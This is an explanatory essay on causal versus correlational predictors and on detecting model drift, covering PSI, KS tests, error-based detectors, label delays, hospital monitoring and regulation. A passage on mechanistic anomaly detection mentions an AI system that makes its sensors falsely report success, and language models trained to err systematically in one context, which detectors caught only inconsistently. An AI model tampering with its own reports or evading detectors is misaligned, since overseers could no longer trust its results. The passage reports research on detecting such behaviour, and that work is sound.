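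*Do predictive models need to be causal?*, a blog post from January 2026, explains why non-causal inputs are often dependable. A hangover this weekend predicts drinking next weekend, although it probably doesn't encourage it, because drinking causes hangovers and people who drink one weekend tend to drink the next. Both links are likely to hold in another city. Other correlations are less dependable. In a well-known practice data set of mushrooms from two North American genera, gill colour and similar traits predict very well whether a mushroom is edible, partly because related species inherited both the traits and the toxins from a common ancestor. A model trained on these data would classify some death caps, which belong to a different genus, as edible.

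Causal relations can also fail to hold in new places. Nastl and Hardt cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. Restricting a model to causes does not protect it when the effect of a cause depends on local conditions.

They also name two cases in which causal knowledge probably would have helped. One is the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. In the other, Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its record system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped the different entries for the same bodily measurement. In both cases the change broke a particular link that the model relied on, but moving from one group of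 states to another may not break such a link.

### When a proxy is worth keeping

*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) starts from this gap between theory and results and works out when a proxy for a missing cause does more good than harm. Suppose that an outcome has two causes, of which the data include only C. The other, U, might be a patient's physiological state, and the proxy X a laboratory measurement that reflects it:

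Y = U + C + e

X = U − C + v

In training, U, C and the noise terms e and v are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of Y from C alone is C. Adding X changes the estimate to 1.5C + 0.5X, because X + C equals U + v, and half of that sum is the best estimate of U.

Let q be the variance of v in a new setting, and m the amount by which the average of U has moved. The mean squared errors are then

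Cause only: 2 + m²

Cause and proxy: 1 + 0.25(1 + m²) + 0.25q

The model without the proxy is better only if q is greater than 3(1 + m²), which means the measurement's own noise must become large relative to the variation and movement of the hidden cause. The multiplier is 3 because the proxy was moderately reliable in training. If it had been more reliable, the model would have given it more weight, and a smaller rise in noise would have made the proxy harmful.

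| What changes after training | Error with cause only | Error with cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise variance of X rises to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Noise variance of X rises to 9 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Average of U rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Both of the last two changes | 6 | 4.5 |

The noise variance has to triple before the two models perform equally well. A change in the average of U makes the proxy more valuable, because X is the only input that reflects it. If that average rises by 2, the noise variance would have to exceed 15 before dropping the proxy improved predictions. A wider spread in C makes no difference to either model. If most natural shifts resemble changes in U or C more than a broken measurement, the results of Nastl and Hardt are to be expected.

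The same example shows why invariant causal prediction so often returns nothing. When the average of U differs between the training environments, so does the average of Y, whether at a given C or at a given C and X. No subset of the inputs passes the test, even though the mechanism for Y never changed. A method that then predicts the overall average does worse than the cause-only model in every environment.

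This happened with real data on bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. Each of the 730 days was an environment, and the inputs were four weather measurements. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the inputs and had a mean squared error of 47.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on all four. The paper's method, which chooses a set of inputs for each day from a summary of that day's weather data, had an error of 33.8. A more flexible model that adjusted every coefficient to the day had the lowest error, 30.4.

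A second test, on incomes in the US states and Puerto Rico, shows a risk of flexibility. One version of the flexible model had an error of 24.1 in Alaska, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression, because Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The paper's method avoided this failure but improved only slightly on ordinary regression overall. Neither test included a model restricted to known causes, so the evidence for the crossover comes from the algebra and simulations.

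### What full robustness would require

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, whatever its design or training. This seems at first to contradict the findings above.

An agent here is anything that uses observations to make a decision aimed at a high score, so an ordinary predictor counts. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best possible average in the same setting. The shifts are interventions on any variable in the environment, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent is told which shift has happened but can't be trained in the new setting. Its decision must not affect the variables that determine the score.

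The proof shows how to read the causal model off the agent's decisions. Suppose the owner of the ice-cream kiosk must decide each morning whether to order a large delivery, which earns as much on a crowded beach as it loses on an empty one. A perfect owner orders whenever the chance of a crowd is above one half. An observer who wants to know whether the bus line affects the crowd can proceed as follows:

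1. Have the bus run every day. The owner orders.
2. Announce that the council will also close the beach on a random share of days, without notice, and raise that share until the owner stops ordering. Suppose this happens at 37.5%. The chance of a crowd is then 0.625p = 0.5, so with the bus running and the beach open, p is 0.8.
3. Cancel the bus. The owner stops ordering.
4. Announce a festival that guarantees a crowd on a random share of days, and raise that share until the owner orders again. If this also happens at 37.5%, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, and p without the bus is 0.2.

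The observer has learned that running the bus raises the chance of a crowd from 20% to 80%, without ever looking at the beach. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks, an observer who asks enough questions of this kind can recover every causal link and probability among the variables that influence the score, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are tasks in which the numbers cancel out exactly. If the agent is slightly imperfect, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and the observer may be unable to detect the weakest links. When the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret under such shifts.

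Their practical example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received the same treatment. To judge these patients' risks without a period of trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do this.

### Why the theorem and the experiment agree

The theorem covers interventions on every relevant variable, while each of the 16 tasks has one natural shift. A model that predicts well in New England can still fail if education no longer affects income. The theorem also applies to agents that come close to the best possible result after every shift, whereas Nastl and Hardt compared models with one another, and the winners usually still lost accuracy in the new domain. Nobody has shown that any of the 42,000 models meets the theorem's standard.

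There is a more basic difference. Having a causal model is not the same as using only causes as inputs. In the example with the laboratory measurement, an agent that knows the whole causal structure, and hears that the noise variance of X is now q, would estimate Y as

C + (X + C)/(1 + q)

Its error is 1 + q/(1 + q), which is 1.5 when q is 1, 1.75 when q is 3 and 1.9 when q is 9. At every noise level, it does better than the cause-only model and at least as well as the fixed model with the proxy. It relies on the measurement less as the noise increases, but never discards it. Restricting a model to causal inputs, as Nastl and Hardt tested, is thus a crude substitute for causal knowledge. It suits someone who expects severe shifts and will get no information about them.

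The theorem also explains why such knowledge is hard to get. If the training data come from a single domain and show only that two variables are correlated, they usually fit both the claim that the first causes the second and the reverse. The right adjustment after an intervention depends on which claim is true. Richens and Everitt conclude that no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret after all such shifts unless it has further data or assumptions that settle the direction.

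### Later versions of the theorem

The original proof doesn't cover agents whose actions change their surroundings, so it leaves out most robots and many of the policies and treatments in earlier sections. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to these agents. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent's decisions can be used to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

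*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) replaces shifts in the environment with a range of goals. According to *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the result requires an agent that is highly competent at all the goals and observes its environment completely. Nayebi relaxes both conditions. The agent needs only low regret on average and may choose partly at random, and a weaker version of the result holds when the agent observes only part of its environment.

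In Nayebi's method, before taking some action n times in the same state, an agent must bet on whether a certain result will follow at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 0.3 and n is 10, a perfect agent bets on "more" when k is 0, 1 or 2 and on "at most" when k is 3 or more. Counting the bets on "more", subtracting one half and dividing by n gives 0.25, close to the true value. The estimate improves as n grows. With n = 1, an agent can bet perfectly while knowing only which outcome is more likely, so success at such short-sighted goals shows very little about what it has learned.

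Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states when none of its goals depend on the difference. The Othello networks are an example, since they were worst at telling apart boards that allowed the same moves. The same limit applies to a model that has only had to predict incomes in states where the usual correlations hold.

Richens and Everitt suggest that their result could help explain systems that work without anyone knowing why, because an analyst could in principle extract a readable causal model from any sufficiently robust controller. The analyst would first have to establish that the controller performs well under interventions on every relevant variable, then record its decisions under many mixtures of those interventions. Richens and Everitt's demonstration used 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no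 variables.

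## A survey-based model whose drift standard monitors missed

No choice of inputs guarantees that a predictive model will stay accurate, so its users need a way to notice when it stops working. Many organisations use software that compares new data with old and alerts them when the two differ. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) constructed a case in which a model grew steadily worse while such comparisons gave no useful warning.

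The data came from a survey of mental health in technology companies, which asks employees about their family history, their employer's policies and how much their mental health interferes with their work. A model made of many small decision trees used 22 of the answers to predict whether a person had sought treatment. About half had. By a standard measure of how much each input affects the predictions, work interference had about six times the influence of the next most influential input.

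The team fitted a structural causal model to the survey and used it to generate artificial respondents. The predictor was about as accurate on them as on real ones. The team then weakened the link from work interference to treatment in 20 equal steps, to half its original strength. This scenario represents employees who still say that their mental health interferes with their work, but more of them doubt that professional help is available or useful, and they try to treat themselves.

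Over the 20 steps, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70 and AUC from 0.85 to 0.74. Precision, the share of people predicted to seek treatment who did so, fell from 0.78 to 0.69. The team had set 0.7 as the minimum precision for a useful screening tool. In 50 repeats of the simulation, precision fell below that minimum after the link had lost, on average, about a third of its strength (95% range: 21% to 44%).

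At every step they ran two tests on single variables and one on all the inputs together. For work interference, both single-variable tests stayed far from their alarm thresholds throughout, and the combined test never raised an alarm. But at 14 of the 21 points measured, one of the single-variable tests raised an alarm for at least one of the 22 inputs. Treatment has no effect on the inputs in the simulation, so their distributions never changed and all these alarms were false. The first came at step 2, when the model was about as accurate as at the start. Step 12 was the only step at which the other single-variable test flagged a change in how many people sought treatment. An analyst would probably have learned to ignore the alarms.

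### Two variables that look the same before and after

A small example shows why tests on single variables can miss a collapse in accuracy. Suppose x and y each equal 1 in 50% of cases, and a model predicts that y equals x.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 and y = 1 | 45% | 25% |
| x = 1 and y = 0 | 5% | 25% |
| x = 0 and y = 1 | 5% | 25% |
| x = 0 and y = 0 | 45% | 25% |
| Share of cases with x = 1 | 50% | 50% |
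| Share of cases with y = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of "y equals x" | 90% | 50% |

The model is now no more accurate than a coin toss, but a test on x alone or y alone compares 50% with 50%, so even a larger sample would not reveal a change. The distribution of the model's predictions is also unchanged, because they depend only on x. To find the problem, an analyst needs cases in which both x and y are known.

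### Tests on inputs

Tests on inputs need no labels, so they can run as soon as new data arrive. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of values that are at most z. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) instead. It sorts the values into bins and compares the old share oᵢ of each bin with the new share nᵢ:

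PSI = Σ (nᵢ − oᵢ) × ln(nᵢ/oᵢ)

If the share of customers who own a home rises from 50% to 70%, the PSI is 0.17. If it rises to 75%, the PSI is 0.27. Only the second value exceeds 0.2, a common threshold for a significant shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes such thresholds as rules of thumb without a theoretical basis or known error rates. Lafrance and colleagues used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

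Testing many inputs produces false alarms. If each of 22 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²², or 68%. A stricter threshold for each test reduces this chance but makes real shifts harder to detect. False alarms can also recur for the same input. In the simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged age at 8 of the 21 points, when chance would produce about one. This is probably because the team compared every step with the same reference sample, so any oddity in that sample would affect every comparison.

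Checking every day causes a similar problem, because an ordinary test will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it often enough. Newer sequential methods avoid this. They work like a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets that the data have changed, at odds that are fair if they have not. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros, so an alarm set at 20 euros has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely during the model's life, however often the analyst checks.

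Some tests examine all the inputs together. Lafrance and colleagues compressed the inputs into five combinations and measured how well these could reproduce the original values. The reconstruction error rises if the inputs no longer vary together as they used to. Another statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures whether cases from the same period resemble one another more than they resemble cases from the other period. Such tests can detect a change in how two inputs are related even if each looks normal on its own, but they don't use any information about the outcome. Solozobov cites a benchmark with more than 2,700 experimental configurations in which no single detector was best for every kind and speed of drift.

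### Tests on errors

Once labels arrive, an analyst can monitor the mistakes themselves. The Drift Detection Method, introduced in 2004, tracks the error rate p over all n cases so far, together with its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It remembers the values at which p + s was lowest and signals drift when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

A lower threshold, which uses 2 instead of 3, triggers a warning. Suppose a model got 10% of its first 1,000 cases wrong. If the error rate jumps to 50%, the method will typically signal drift after about 50 more cases. If the rate rises only to 12%, the running average will probably never reach the threshold of 12.8%.

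Another method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it at different points into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than chance would explain, ADWIN discards the older part. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

These methods would have detected the fall in the two-variable example, whatever its cause, but only once the outcomes were known. Lafrance and colleagues measured the effect of this delay with a simple rule that raises an alarm when precision is more than 5 percentage points below its starting value. They assumed the model handles 300 people a day, so each step of the drift lasts less than two days.

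| Delay before the outcome is known | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Step 6 |
| One week | Step 10 |
| One month | None within 20 steps |
| One year | None within 20 steps |

The last two rows depend on the assumed speed of the drift. The whole drift takes about five weeks, so labels that arrive a month late can't reveal much of it before the simulation ends. If the same change took five years, a one-month delay would matter little. The alarm at step 6 was also partly luck. Each precision figure is based on fewer than 300 positive predictions, so chance alone can move it by 2 or 3 points. The rule raised no alarm for the next three steps, then raised one at every step from 10 onwards.

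Lafrance and colleagues recommend running their simulation as a stress test before anyone relies on the model, because the outcome might take months to observe in mental health care. When they halved the strength of the links from each of the next four most influential inputs, precision never stayed below 0.7. An employer who had run this test would know to watch the answer about work interference. The result for that answer also held with three other causal graphs, including a deliberately implausible one, and the limit was reached after a weakening of 30% to 40%.

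But someone has to think of the right scenario first. The simulation also assumes that no unrecorded common cause affects the answers, and uses simple equations for each link. It shows how the model would respond to such a change, but is not evidence that employees' behaviour has changed in this way.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

When labels are late, an analyst can try to estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model gives case i a probability pᵢ of a positive outcome, and its probabilities are calibrated, its expected accuracy is

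(1/n) × Σ max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

This works if the mix of cases changes while the probabilities stay correct. For example, if a fraud model receives more borderline transactions than before, its average confidence falls, and so does the estimated accuracy. In the two-variable example, however, the model would still assign a probability of 90% to each prediction, so the estimated accuracy would stay at 90% while the true accuracy fell to 50%.

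Other methods make different assumptions:

- Disagreement between models. If two models trained in different ways begin to give different answers, at least one of them is probably getting worse. A change that misleads both equally goes unnoticed.
- Early labels. If customers usually report 40% of frauds within a week, then 40 early reports imply about 100 frauds in all. If they have started to report 80% within a week, the same 40 reports imply only 50.
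- Signs from daily work, such as complaints or the number of decisions that staff overrule. These can reveal errors of any kind, but they take days or weeks to appear and also change for unrelated reasons, such as a new policy.

Solozobov tested how much such substitutes can reveal, using 590,540 online purchases made over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first month and applied it to each of the next five. The monitoring system combined tests on 52 inputs, tests on the model's scores and measures of the model's uncertainty into one score. It also accounted for the age and completeness of the available labels.

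Solozobov created the drift artificially. In one version, he added growing amounts of random noise to three inputs. In another, he added noise and also changed some of the labels. In a third, he left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate purchases. A month counted as a detection if the combined score was at least 0.05 lower than for the same month without the drift. The table also gives the model's F1 score, which was low from the beginning.

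| Artificial drift | Months detected | F1, first month after training | F1, fifth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.178 | 0.142 |
| Noise in three inputs | 5 of 5 | 0.179 | 0.123 |
| Noise and changed labels | 5 of 5 | 0.171 | 0.041 |
| Frauds relabelled, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 | 0.162 | 0.008 |

The system never detected the most harmful change. It monitored only the model's inputs and outputs, which were identical to those in the version without drift. It therefore could not have detected the change, so the experiment illustrates this limit but does not test it.

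The perfect detection rate for noisy inputs also doesn't show that the noise always harmed the model. In the first month, the noise drove the measure of input stability to its worst possible value, yet the model's F1 score was no lower than without the noise. An alarm that month would have correctly signaled a change in the inputs, but not a decline in the model's performance. The definition of a detection is generous too, because it relies on a comparison with the same month without artificial drift, which a bank would not have. Even without artificial drift, the combined score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five months, mainly because the system treats older and less complete labels as weaker evidence. How fast it falls depends on a decay rate and weights that Solozobov chose.

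He concludes that organisations need to check real outcomes regularly, at intervals shorter than the longest undetected failure they could accept. They don't have to wait for every label. If a bank immediately investigates 200 randomly chosen transactions, and its model used to be right 90% of the time on such a sample, the measured accuracy will have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be easy to detect. For outcomes as rare as fraud, the bank would need a much larger sample, or one that deliberately includes more suspicious cases. Flu Trends could be checked without such samples because the official figures arrived within two weeks.

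### Finding the mechanism that changed

Analysts can't tell what went wrong from a fall in accuracy alone. Some methods try to divide the fall among the mechanisms of a causal model by replacing each old mechanism with its new version and recalculating the accuracy. Barboza and colleagues cite 2025 work by Komnick and colleagues that explains drift by attributing changes in performance to particular mechanisms.

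Suppose that x influences y and the model again predicts that y equals x. Its accuracy stays at 85% in cases with x = 0, but in cases with x = 1 accuracy falls from 95% to 55% because y depends less on x. The share of cases with x = 1 also falls, from 50% to 20%.

| Share of cases with x = 1 | Accuracy when x = 1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old (50%) | Old (95%) | 90% |
| New (20%) | Old (95%) | 87% |
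| Old (50%) | New (55%) | 70% |
| New (20%) | New (55%) | 79% |

The total fall is 11 points, but the contribution of each change depends on which comes first. If the mix of cases changes first, it lowers the result by 3 points and the weaker link lowers it by another 8. If the link changes first, it lowers the result by 20 points and the new mix then raises it by 9. Averaging the two orders gives a loss of 14 points from the link and a gain of 3 points from the mix. Economists use the same kind of average, called the Shapley value, to divide the proceeds of a joint venture.

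The calculation requires labels from after the change and a correct causal graph. In the two-variable example from the beginning of this section, x could be a cause of y that has lost its influence, or an instrument measuring y that has broken. The table of frequencies would be exactly the same in both cases, before and after the change, but repairing x would restore accuracy only in the second case.

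Barboza and colleagues looked for statistical signatures that might distinguish the five kinds of drift in their causal taxonomy. They measured how far the inputs in each window of 200 cases had moved from their original distribution. They also fitted a simple model to each window and measured how much its probabilities differed from those of a model fitted before the change.

| Kind of drift | Inputs | Relation of outcome to inputs | Loss of accuracy |
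|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Changed | Changed | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | Changed | Changed | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | Changed | Changed | Moderate |
| Target | Unchanged | Changed | Moderate to high |
| Structural | Varied | Varied | Varied |

Only target drift has a distinctive pattern, and that pattern disappears if some of the inputs are effects of the outcome. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift differ only in how much they reduce accuracy, and the ranges of these reductions overlap. The measured relation between inputs and outcome changed even under exogenous drift, probably because the simple model fits each range of inputs differently.

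When two kinds of drift happened at once, both affected the measurements. For example, a cold winter that coincides with a new electricity tariff would change both the inputs and the way people respond to them, making the sources of drift even harder to separate. Barboza and colleagues suggest using data from interventions, because observations alone may not identify the mechanism that changed. In the two-variable example, an engineer could identify it by testing the instrument on a case where y is known.

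The right response to an alarm also depends on what has changed. In experiments, Barboza and colleagues paired a continuously learning decision tree with the Drift Detection Method. The detector helped in some cases of endogenous drift, but in others, particularly when the variables had nonlinear relationships, the tree did better without it. The researchers suggest that discarding old knowledge helps when the new pattern contradicts it, but is wasteful when the change has only brought in unfamiliar cases.

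A causal model of the old data can also mislead after a change. The team fitted one to Australian electricity prices and used it to generate artificial training cases for a program that predicts whether the price will rise or fall. With labels arriving about two days late, adding 100 artificial cases raised the program's accuracy over the next two days from 71.8% to 80.8%. Adding 10,000 lowered it to 61.0%, apparently because the artificial cases reflected conditions that no longer held.

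### Flagging unusual reasons inside a model

A different proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, looks at how a model arrives at a prediction. Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, set it out in 2022. It starts with a set of trusted cases in which the model gives good answers for the usual reasons. When the model later gives a similar answer, the detector checks whether the same internal process produced it. If not, a person should investigate, even if the answer looks normal.

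Christiano wanted to catch an AI system that makes its sensors report success when its task has failed. The idea might also apply to an ordinary predictor, such as the classifier that recognised diseased tissue by the direction of the light. If researchers had a trusted set of images in which the classifier responded to the tissue itself, a diagnosis based on the lighting should look different inside the network from the diagnoses in that set.

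Nobody can yet explain a large network's answers completely, so researchers use statistical substitutes. One is to record the network's internal numbers, a, on the trusted cases and calculate their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. The detector then measures how far a new case lies from that average, allowing for the directions in which the numbers usually vary:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

A large value means the network is in an unusual state. In 2025 David Johnston and colleagues tested this and many other detectors on language models that researchers had trained to answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another. Some detectors separated the two kinds of answers very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The team concluded that the methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and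 better ways to evaluate them.

Even a perfect mechanistic anomaly detector would have missed the drift in the mental health survey, because the employees' behaviour had changed but the model still processed each set of answers exactly as before. Mechanistic anomaly detection can help only when new conditions change what happens inside the model.

### Monitoring in hospitals

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025. Of these hospitals, 74% had at least some models from the company that supplied their record software. A hospital can check such a model's errors without knowing how the model works, but not knowing makes it harder to trace a fall in accuracy to a particular mechanism.

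In 2024, 79% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% didn't know whether they did. These figures are self-reported, and a yearly review would count as much as a daily test. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the research, gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitored at all, but that seems to be the figure for all or most models. It also reports that most hospitals that monitored had no continuous drift detection.

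Hospitals that want to monitor their models better have little evidence to guide them. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the research on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied. Ordinary fluctuations also make hospital data hard to interpret. The review of hospital AI mentions a model for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. A hospital that saw only the change from 0.74 to 0.66 might conclude that the model was failing.

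Many models also lack a baseline for monitoring their benefit to patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to registered prospective trials, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For the others, a hospital can compare a device's current accuracy with its initial accuracy, but it has no measured benefit to patients to compare with.

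### What regulators ask for

US rules require manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Such reporting works best when a device fails visibly. If a model gradually gets worse at ranking patients, there may be no single event to report.

The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance for banks, SR 11-7, called for ongoing validation of models, including comparing predictions with actual outcomes. Solozobov points out that it did not define what evidence is adequate before those outcomes are known. International banking standards also call for testing credit models against actual defaults, which may take months to occur.

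The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, formally requires more. Article 72 obliges providers of high-risk systems to set up post-sale monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The rules were originally to apply from August 2026 for many of these systems and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. In Solozobov's reading, the Act has the same gap as the banking rules because it requires continuous monitoring but does not specify what evidence is enough while labels are missing. A provider that tested only inputs could produce regular reports and still miss a failure like the one in the survey model.
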